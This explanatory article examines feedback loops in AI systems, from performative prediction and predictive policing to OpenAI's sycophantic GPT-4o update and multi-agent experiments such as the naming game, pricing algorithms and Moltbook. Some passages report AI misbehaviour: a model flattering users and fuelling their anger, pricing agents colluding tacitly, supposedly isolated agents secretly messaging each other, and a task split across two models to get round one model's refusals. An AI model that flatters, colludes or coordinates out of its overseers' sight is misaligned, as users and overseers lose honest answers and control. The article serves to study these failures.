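Developers can sometimes stabilise a loop by keeping old data. Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) proved in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that using data from earlier rounds makes retraining converge for a wider class of problems. In the example, if b is −1.2 and each estimate comes from equal amounts of data from the last two rounds, the sequence becomes 0, 10, 4, 1.6, 6.6, 5.1 and settles near 4.5. The older data reduce the model's response to the latest swing. When b is 1.2,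 the same method only slows the growth, because both rounds push the estimate in the same direction.

Real deployments are often more complicated. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) lists extensions in which the data depend on every model used so far, or on the predictions of several decision-makers. In either case, a developer who measured only the latest model's effect on the data would misjudge whether the feedback loop was stable.

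These loops arise from an overlooked interaction between the model and the source of its data. But b is a property of the whole loop, so a developer can't find it by inspecting the model or the viewers separately. It also predicts whether the estimates will settle, run away or oscillate, so it remains a useful system-level variable even after the interaction is known.

### Predictive policing

Predictive policing software forecasts where crimes will occur so that police can send officers there. According to *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), the data used by the best-known product, PredPol, included crimes that officers had discovered. The primer also cites a comparison with earthquake prediction. Seismographs record earthquakes wherever they happen, whereas officers discover crimes only where they go.

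*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign et al., 2017) models predictive policing as an urn of balls in two colours, one for each of two neighbourhoods. Each day, the police department draws a ball at random, sends an officer to the matching neighbourhood and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, the department adds another ball of the same colour, which makes future visits to that neighbourhood more likely.

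Suppose an officer has a 60% chance of discovering a crime on a visit to neighbourhood A and a 30% chance in B. An allocation in proportion to those rates would send two-thirds of the visits to A. Starting with ten balls for each neighbourhood, and ignoring random variation, the urn develops like this:

| Balls for A | Balls for B | Share of visits to A |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 91% |
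| 100,000 | 1,000 | 99% |

The share of visits to neighbourhood A keeps rising towards 100%, although the crime rates never change. A produces more discoveries both because it has more crime and because it receives more visits, but in the urn all of these discoveries count as evidence of crime. Even if the two rates were equal, a run of early discoveries in one neighbourhood could leave it with more visits permanently.

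The researchers also propose corrections to the data that leave the prediction software unchanged. In the urn, for instance, the department could add a ball for a discovery in A only with a probability equal to B's current share of the balls, and a ball for a discovery in B only with a probability equal to A's share. This cancels the advantage of receiving more visits, so two balls for A would be added for every one for B, and A's share of visits would settle at two-thirds.

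Ensign and colleagues support their argument with proofs and simulations, including some simulations that use a version of PredPol built by other researchers. This is good evidence that the method can create a runaway feedback loop, but it doesn't show how much a particular city's patrols have shifted. Residents also report crimes, which weakens the loop because those reports depend less on where officers go.

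Predictive policing is an example of an overlooked interaction. The prediction software works as designed if its data represent crime evenly across areas, but the patrols it directs make the data uneven. To predict how the system will develop, an analyst still needs to know the share of patrol visits each area receives, which depends on both the software and the police.

### When people misread the machine

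People adapt to machines, and their adaptations can cause failures too. Rushby suggests that giving components more autonomy can make a system more resilient, but warns that intelligent components may then act against the system's goals. His example is the pilots' actions on Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009.

In the 1990s, Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied airline pilots who had been surprised by cockpit automation. An autopilot has many modes, such as holding an altitude or following a set rate of descent, and the same pilot action can have different effects in different modes. The automation can also change mode without a direct command, for example when the aircraft reaches a target altitude. Sarter and Woods concluded from surveys and simulator studies that most of the pilots' difficulties came from losing track of the current mode or not fully understanding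 how the automation would behave in unusual situations.

On early versions of the Airbus A320, pilots used the same knob to set a descent as an angle or as a speed. A display of "33" could therefore mean an angle of 3.3 degrees (roughly 800 feet per minute at a typical approach speed) or a speed of 3,300 feet per minute. Investigators considered confusion between the two modes a likely explanation for a crash near Strasbourg in 1992. The knob and the autopilot both worked as designed, but together they made it easy for a pilot to command a descent about four times as fast as intended.

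Automation surprise usually comes from an overlooked interaction, and designers can reduce it by making a system's modes easier to distinguish. An autopilot has a finite list of modes, which designers can display and pilots can study. This remedy is harder to apply to learned components, because nobody has a complete list of the conditions under which a neural network behaves differently.

### Biases that pass between people and AI

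People's judgements can also change to match a machine's. *How human-AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments with 1,401 participants in which interacting with a biased AI system made people's judgements more biased. This amplification was significantly greater than in interactions between people.

An AI system can amplify a bias in human answers by learning to predict them as accurately as possible. Suppose people call an ambiguous face sad 55% of the time and happy 45% of the time. A model that has to give one answer, and can't tell such faces apart, makes the fewest errors by always answering "sad". This turns a 5-point bias, measured from an even split, into a 50-point one. Someone who trusts the model may then call such faces sad more often.

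The Debrief reports that participants were less influenced by an AI system's answers when the researchers told them that the answers came from another person. The researchers think people expect AI to be more accurate than people. Interacting with an accurate AI system improved participants' judgements.

Whether such a bias would keep growing depends on how much the model amplifies it and how far people move towards the model. Suppose people have a bias of 2 points and a model trained on their answers quadruples it to 8. If people then move a quarter of the way towards the model, their bias rises to 3.5 points. Each cycle of training and use multiplies the bias by 1.75, so it keeps growing until something limits it. If the model only doubled people's bias and people moved a tenth of the way, the multiplier would be 1.1. With no other influence on people, any amplification by the model would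 make the multiplier greater than 1, but in reality other people and direct experience pull judgements back.

The findings show that biases can pass from people to a model and back to people, amplified. They don't measure what would happen after many rounds of retraining outside the laboratory. Researchers can describe the mechanism one step at a time, as an interaction between a model's training and people's trust in it. The multiplier would be a useful system-level variable if researchers could show that it predicts later rounds. To do that, they would need to follow the same people and repeatedly retrained models.

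### The over-agreeable GPT-4o update

ChatGPT provides a documented case of user feedback changing a model's behaviour. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

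OpenAI trains such updates with reinforcement learning that combines several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included changes intended to make better use of memory (information about a user from earlier conversations) and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

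Two changes that are harmless on their own can combine to do this. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users rate them 5 and 8. The total reward is the main score plus w times the user rating.

| Changes made | w | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 8 | 6 |
| Either one alone | 0.4 | 10 | 9.2 |
| Both | 0.8 | 12 | 12.4 |

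Training favours the frank answer after either change but the flattering answer after both. A team that tested each change separately would approve both.

OpenAI tested the combined model, but its release process had no test for sycophancy. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Their approval was weak evidence against sycophancy, because users may like a sycophantic model. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results.

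By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm and began restoring the previous version the next day, a process that took about 24 hours. It then added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to block releases over behavioural problems such as deception and unreliability, even when the evidence is qualitative and user tests look good. It also planned to let some users try certain updates early and give feedback.

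The failure was mainly an overlooked interaction between reward signals. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models already discouraged sycophancy, but the company didn't check for it before release. This account comes from OpenAI itself, which calls its diagnosis early and has not published the weights or an experiment that removes one change at a time. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much the user ratings contributed compared with the other changes.

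The update was also too short-lived to show a runaway loop like the one in the video example, since user ratings influenced one round of training and OpenAI withdrew the result within days. A faster loop may operate within a conversation, without retraining. Dohnány and colleagues propose that a chatbot's tendencies and a person's cognitive biases can reinforce each other over a long conversation, strengthening harmful beliefs in vulnerable users and increasing their isolation. If a user voices a suspicion and the chatbot agrees, the user may state it more confidently in the next message, which gives the chatbot more to agree with.

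This is a proposed framework and does not measure how often such loops occur. If it is right, rating single replies is a poor way to detect the problem, because each reply may seem only slightly too agreeable. In its first statement about the update, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI similarly admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how users' interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A better test would follow whole conversations and measure whether the user's confidence in a false belief rises from one message to the next.

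## Groups of interacting AI agents

An AI agent is a program that chooses and carries out actions with little supervision. Most agents in recent experiments are language models connected to ordinary software, which gives them instructions, a record of past events and a way to act. When agents interact, each one's output becomes part of another's input, so a group can develop patterns of behaviour without a person taking part. Similar agents can also behave alike without influencing each other, which can be mistaken for a pattern that developed through interaction.

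### Influence or resemblance

Suppose a model picks A 90% of the time when asked for a letter. If ten copies that have never been in contact are each asked once, there is about a 93% chance that at least eight will pick A. Someone who saw only the answers might think the copies had reached an agreement.

The simplest way to check whether a group's behaviour depends on interaction is to run the agents separately, with everything else unchanged. If the behaviour still appears, interaction isn't needed to produce it. Researchers can also record a group and shuffle the records, for example by shifting each agent's moves in time relative to the others'. This preserves each agent's habits, but its moves no longer line up with its partners' moves. If a pattern is just as strong after shuffling, it doesn't depend on how the agents respond to each other.

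A pattern that disappears after shuffling may not have come from interaction between the agents. If all the agents react to the same news, shuffling will destroy the resulting pattern too, even though no agent influenced another. A stricter control gives each agent messages recorded from a different group, so that it still receives realistic input but can't affect the messages it receives next.

Comparing a group with the average of its members isn't enough to show that they influenced each other. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) cites experiments by Erisken and colleagues, who could not predict a group's behaviour from a linear combination of each model's separate results. But the way a group combines its answers can produce the same result even when the agents don't influence each other. For example, if three agents each vote yes 60% of the time,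 independently, the majority votes yes 64.8% of the time.

All these controls assume that the separate agents are isolated from one another. In August 2026, METR reported that supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and acted together. Researchers who use isolated agents for comparison therefore need to verify the isolation.

### The naming game

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, adapted a game that researchers had already used with people. Every agent in a group was a copy of the same model, which was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of three versions of Meta's Llama. Each interaction went as follows:

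1. Software picked two agents at random and showed each a list of names, usually ten letters of the alphabet. It shuffled the list each time.
2. Each agent chose a letter without knowing the other's choice. If the letters matched, both gained 100 points, and otherwise both lost 50.
3. The software added the result to each agent's memory, which held its last five interactions.

The prompt did not mention a population, and no agent earned anything for group-wide agreement. If ten letters are equally popular, only one pair in ten will match at first. Yet in groups of 24, one letter became dominant by the 15th population-wide round for every model except Llama 2, which took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached a consensus at a comparable speed.

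An agent almost always repeated a letter that had just produced a match. In games with only two letters, it usually switched after a mismatch. A letter that gained a small lead therefore produced more matches, and more agents began using it. The winning letter varied from run to run, so the model's tendencies alone didn't determine the result.

Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected in 2025 that the models recognise this well-known game from their training text and reproduce its known outcome. That could explain why the agents try to converge. But the 24 agents could not have learned from training text which letter their own group was settling on, so they still needed the history of their interactions.

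Some letters won more often than others. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, groups always settled on A, but this needs no group-level explanation because agents overwhelmingly chose A on their first move. In games with only Q and M, no model showed a statistically detectable preference on its first move, but groups still favoured one letter over the other.

Ashery and colleagues traced how this happened with Llama 3.1. Agents chose M 50.8% of the time in their first interaction and 48.7% in their second, neither of which differs significantly from an even split. In the third, the figure rose to 56.3%. The difference came from how agents responded to mirror-image histories:

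| First interaction | Second interaction | Next choice |
|---|---|---|
| Played M, partner played Q | Played Q, partner played M | M, 84.8% of the time |
| Played Q, partner played M | Played M, partner played Q | Q, 45.1% of the time |

If the model treated the two letters alike, these percentages would be equal.

Ashery and colleagues conclude that a collective bias can arise among agents with no individual bias, but the agents lack individual bias only when their memories are empty. A single agent responds unequally to mirror-image histories, which a researcher could find by giving one agent invented histories. Interaction supplies the histories that bring out this preference, then amplifies it from a slight one into a consensus. The practical warning still holds, because a developer who tested only agents with empty memories would miss the bias.

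The researchers then set up a convention by filling every agent's memory with one letter, and tried to overturn it by adding committed agents that always played the other. In experiments with people, a committed minority of about 25% had been enough. Among language models, the smallest share that worked ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group already used. For Llama 3, one committed agent in a group of 48 was enough. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the less favoured letter without any committed agents. Groups of language models therefore have no general tipping point, and a developer would have to measure the required share for each model and convention.

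### Pricing algorithms

Competing sellers have an incentive to undercut each other, which normally keeps prices down. In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and three co-authors reported that simple learning programs could keep prices high in a simulated market without communicating and without instructions to collude. Each program kept a table of estimates, Q(s, a), of the long-run profit from charging price a when the sellers' last prices were s. After each round it updated one entry:

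new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (profit + δ × highest Q for the next situation).

Here α sets how fast the program learns, and δ sets how much weight it gives to later profits. With two sellers, the programs typically earned 70–90% of the extra profit a perfect cartel would have made.

High prices alone might only mean that the programs had not discovered the benefit of undercutting, so the researchers forced one program to cut its price. The other cut its price in response, and over the next several rounds both returned to the high price.

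An invented example shows how such a response can support high prices. Suppose each seller earns 10 per round at the high price and 6 during a price war, and a seller that undercuts earns 15 for one round, then faces five rounds of price war. Undercutting gains 5 now and loses 4 in each of the next five rounds. If δ is 0.95, those losses are worth about 17 today, so undercutting doesn't pay. If δ is 0.3, they are worth about 1.7, so undercutting pays. In the simulations, too, profits fell as the researchers reduced δ from its usual high value.

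The main objection is that such results depend on the set-up. Calvano's programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle, in a market that hardly changed. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found that programs ended up near competitive prices if they also updated their estimates for prices they hadn't charged. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin argued that some apparent collusion comes from programs that explore too little. Forcing one program to cut its price helps to distinguish this from real collusion, because a rival that is merely stuck at a high price would not be expected to retaliate.

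Language models don't need the long training that Calvano's programs did. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer put agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4 in a similar market, where they quickly reached prices above the competitive level. Seemingly harmless changes to the wording of the prompt affected how high prices went. The researchers also found evidence that concern about price wars contributed to the high prices. A model can learn about price wars from its training text, so its agents may start with a strategy that Calvano's programs had to discover through play.

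Evidence from real markets is less direct. Stephanie Assad and other economists studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. Among stations that adopted it, profit margins rose only at those with local competitors. Where two or three stations competed, margins rose only if all of them had adopted it, as one would expect if the effect depends on interaction between the programs. The economists had to use sudden changes in pricing to infer which stations used the software, and they couldn't inspect how it set prices.

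### Riedl's test for synergy

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested whether agents together carry synergistic information about their group's future, as the two switches did about the lamp. One of his measures is

S = I(V; V′) − [I(X₁; V′) + … + I(Xₙ; V′)].

I(A; B) is the number of bits of information that A gives about B. V is the group's current error, V′ is its error in the next round, and X₁ to Xₙ describe what each agent is doing now. A positive S means that the group's current error gives more information about its next error than the sum of what each agent's current behaviour gives separately.

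Agents that merely resemble each other score low on this measure. If the current error and each of ten identical agents give the same 0.3 bits about the next error, S is 0.3 − 3, or −2.7. Resemblance therefore can't explain a positive score, but a negative score doesn't rule out synergy, since shared information may outweigh the synergy. Unlike effective information, S can be estimated from recorded behaviour without knowing the probability of every possible transition.

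Riedl had groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents guess whole numbers that had to add up to a hidden target. The agents didn't know the size of the group or each other's guesses. After each round, they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

Identical agents can fail indefinitely at a task in which their whole-number guesses must add up to a target. If the target is 234 and all ten agents guess 23, the total is 230. If they all respond to "too low" by guessing 24, the total is 240, and the next round may take them back to 23. They can succeed only if they behave differently from one another, for example if four guess 24 and six guess 23.

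Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts:

| Prompt | Result |
|---|---|
| Rules of the game only | Synergy, but little alignment between agents |
| Rules and a persona for each agent, such as an occupation and personality | Synergy and more stable differences between agents |
| Persona and an instruction to consider what the other agents might do | The most differentiation, and joint behaviour that predicted the group's next error |

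To check these results, he compared the data with shuffled versions. One kind of shuffling mixed up the agents' identities, and another kept each agent's sequence but shifted it in time.

On the measure S, the combined evidence for synergy was highly significant, but the evidence in any single group was weaker. Only about 3.5% of groups had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the 5% or so expected by chance. Together, these results suggest a slight shift across many groups. The test can therefore support a claim about groups of this kind, but it does not show which of them coordinated.

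The prompts also did not significantly change how often groups found the target. Neither synergy nor shared information predicted success on its own, but groups with more of both did better. This fits the game, in which agents need both a common aim and different guesses. With the third prompt, however, groups of three agents gave no more information about the next error than the best pair among them. Riedl concludes that the agents coordinated mostly by responding to the same feedback, not through complex combinations of roles.

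Results were similar for three other large models, but agents based on the small Llama 3.1 8B mostly kept swinging between totals that were too high and too low. Some agents based on Alibaba's Qwen3 got stuck in endless reasoning trying to reconcile their own search with the group's confusing feedback. Riedl used only one task and did not test whether a group does better than a single agent.

Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, go further and propose that a system's behaviour is emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task. This definition correctly excludes agents that merely behave alike, because perfectly synchronised or cloned agents can provide only redundant information. But it can also exclude patterns that arise from interaction. Once a group playing the naming game has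 reached a consensus, any one agent's choice reveals everyone else's, so the information is redundant even though only interaction could have produced the consensus. A researcher would have to look for synergy while the convention was still forming.

### Can a group have abilities or goals of its own?

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) uses "emergent agency" for abilities or goals that a collective has but none of its members do. For example, a termite colony can build a mound that no single termite could, and an observer can predict much of what the colony does by treating the mound as its goal. The term excludes skills that individual agents acquire under pressure from other agents, such as tool use in hide-and-seek.

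A group can have an ability that none of its members has without that ability being emergent in this sense. Hammond and colleagues describe experiments in which people combined a capable model that refused harmful requests with a weaker one that did not. Each model alone succeeded less than 3% of the time at producing deliberately vulnerable code, while the combination succeeded 43% of the time. A person had divided the task so that each model did the part it could do and would not refuse. Hammond and colleagues treat this as an accumulation of abilities. Testing each model separately would miss this serious security problem, but the properties of the two models and the division of labour fully explain it.

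By Dennett's standard, a goal should be attributed to a group only when doing so helps to predict the group's behaviour. For example, moderation programs on a social network might together shift users' political views, although each is programmed only to increase engagement or filter out unwanted posts. This shift alone wouldn't establish a collective goal, because it could be a side effect. Better evidence would come from blocking the usual way the programs shift views and seeing whether they find another, much as termites repair a damaged mound.

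Hammond and colleagues call their discussion of collective agency speculative. They knew of no case among advanced agents, such as those based on language models, and none that posed an obvious risk in simpler systems. The naming game and the pricing experiments don't change this much. A shared convention is a group pattern, but the results don't require us to attribute a goal to the group in addition to the agents' own aim of scoring points.

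Darius and colleagues ask which arrangements of agents are likely to produce emergent behaviour. They use Jochen Fromm's classification, which sorts emergence into four types by how the whole affects its parts. They set aside the fourth type, which covers entirely new levels of organisation such as life and culture.

| Type | Feedback from the whole to its parts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I | None | A clock, or waves on water |
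| II | A single loop, which may be stable or unstable | Language models trained on web pages that language models wrote |
| III | Many loops, some of them slow | Opinion groups on a social network |

They conclude that Type I doesn't apply to interacting intelligent agents, which leaves the other two types. A Type II system is stable if some feedback restrains it, for instance if people correct false web pages before the next model trains on them. Without such corrections, errors in one model's output can become training data for the next.

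They tentatively place naming conventions in a form of Type III in which a change of circumstances removes an obstacle, as the extinction of the dinosaurs did for mammals. This is a poor fit, as they partly concede, because it isn't clear what the obstacle or the change would be. A single reinforcing loop explains the naming game better, since a letter becomes more rewarding as more agents use it. In their scheme, a loop with only reinforcing feedback should be unstable, but this one produces a lasting consensus once every agent uses the same letter. The classification can help engineers list the loops in a design, but they would need to simulate or measure those loops to find out what behaviour results.

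### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network intended only for AI agents, opened in January 2026. Within days, its accounts had founded a religion called Crustafarianism, discussed their own consciousness and posted manifestos against humanity. Many commentators took this to be spontaneous machine behaviour.

Accounts of Moltbook disagree about how much people were involved. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes over two million registered agents interacting without human users. But Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, reports that security researchers traced a claimed 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 human accounts, and that a flaw had let people post as any agent.

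Li tried to separate the two influences by the timing of posts. Most agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that wakes an agent at regular intervals to check the site. A person can prompt an agent at any moment, which makes its posts less regular. Li measured this irregularity by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts by their average. Gaps of 3.5, 4 and 4.5 hours give about 0.1, while gaps of 0.1, 0.2 and 11.7 hours give about 1.4.

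Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li classed the 15.3% that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% that scored above 1 as human-influenced. The rest were unclear. He then looked for the first account to post on each of six themes that had attracted attention. None of these accounts was clearly autonomous by this measure. The accounts that started the posts about consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency all had irregular timing.

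This is useful evidence against taking the famous posts at face value, but the classification of individual accounts is doubtful, because an autonomous agent on an unreliable computer can post irregularly and a person can schedule posts at regular intervals. Li found no significant association between timing and either promotional content or the characteristics of the accounts' owners, so he relied on a 44-hour shutdown to validate the method. He gives conflicting accounts of what happened next, writing in one place that human-influenced accounts returned first and made up 87.7% of those posting in the first six hours, and in another that autonomous agents resumed before human operators re-engaged. The site had also reset every agent's login, so even an autonomous agent needed a person to reconnect it.

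*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), a larger study that avoids the need to classify each account, analysed 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from the site's first 40 days. It found that 91.4% of authors never returned to their own threads and only 3.3% of interactions were reciprocated, compared with 22–60% on human platforms. In 92.5% of communities, every topic appeared in roughly equal proportions, whereas an earlier analysis had found that agents formed communities around particular themes.

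They trace much of the behaviour to files of instructions that agents downloaded from the site. The files changed six times during the study, so behaviour could be compared before and after the changes. Limits on posting had immediate effects. Agents ignored general advice, such as to upvote good posts, until it became a step in the checklist they carried out at each visit. These were not controlled experiments, and other things on the site changed too, but social influence among the agents does not easily explain why they acted on checklist steps and not on general advice.

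The phrase "my human" is a smaller example of the same thing. According to Li, it appeared in 17.2% of posts before the shutdown. The site's instructions included the phrase, though it could look like slang that agents had picked up from each other.

Agents with the same instructions, and often similar models, will produce similar posts even if none of them learns from another. *Modeling Emotional Dynamics in Agent-to-Agent Interactions on Moltbook* (2026) cites a study that found strong behavioural inertia and minimal evidence of social learning on the site, despite dense interaction. However, the low rate of replies doesn't show that language models are incapable of social behaviour. Zerhoudi and colleagues say that Moltbook's agents had no lasting memory between sessions, whereas each agent in the naming game could see its last five interactions. A fairer test would give agents memory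 of earlier exchanges, then compare those that see each other's posts with copies that receive the same instructions but an unrelated feed.
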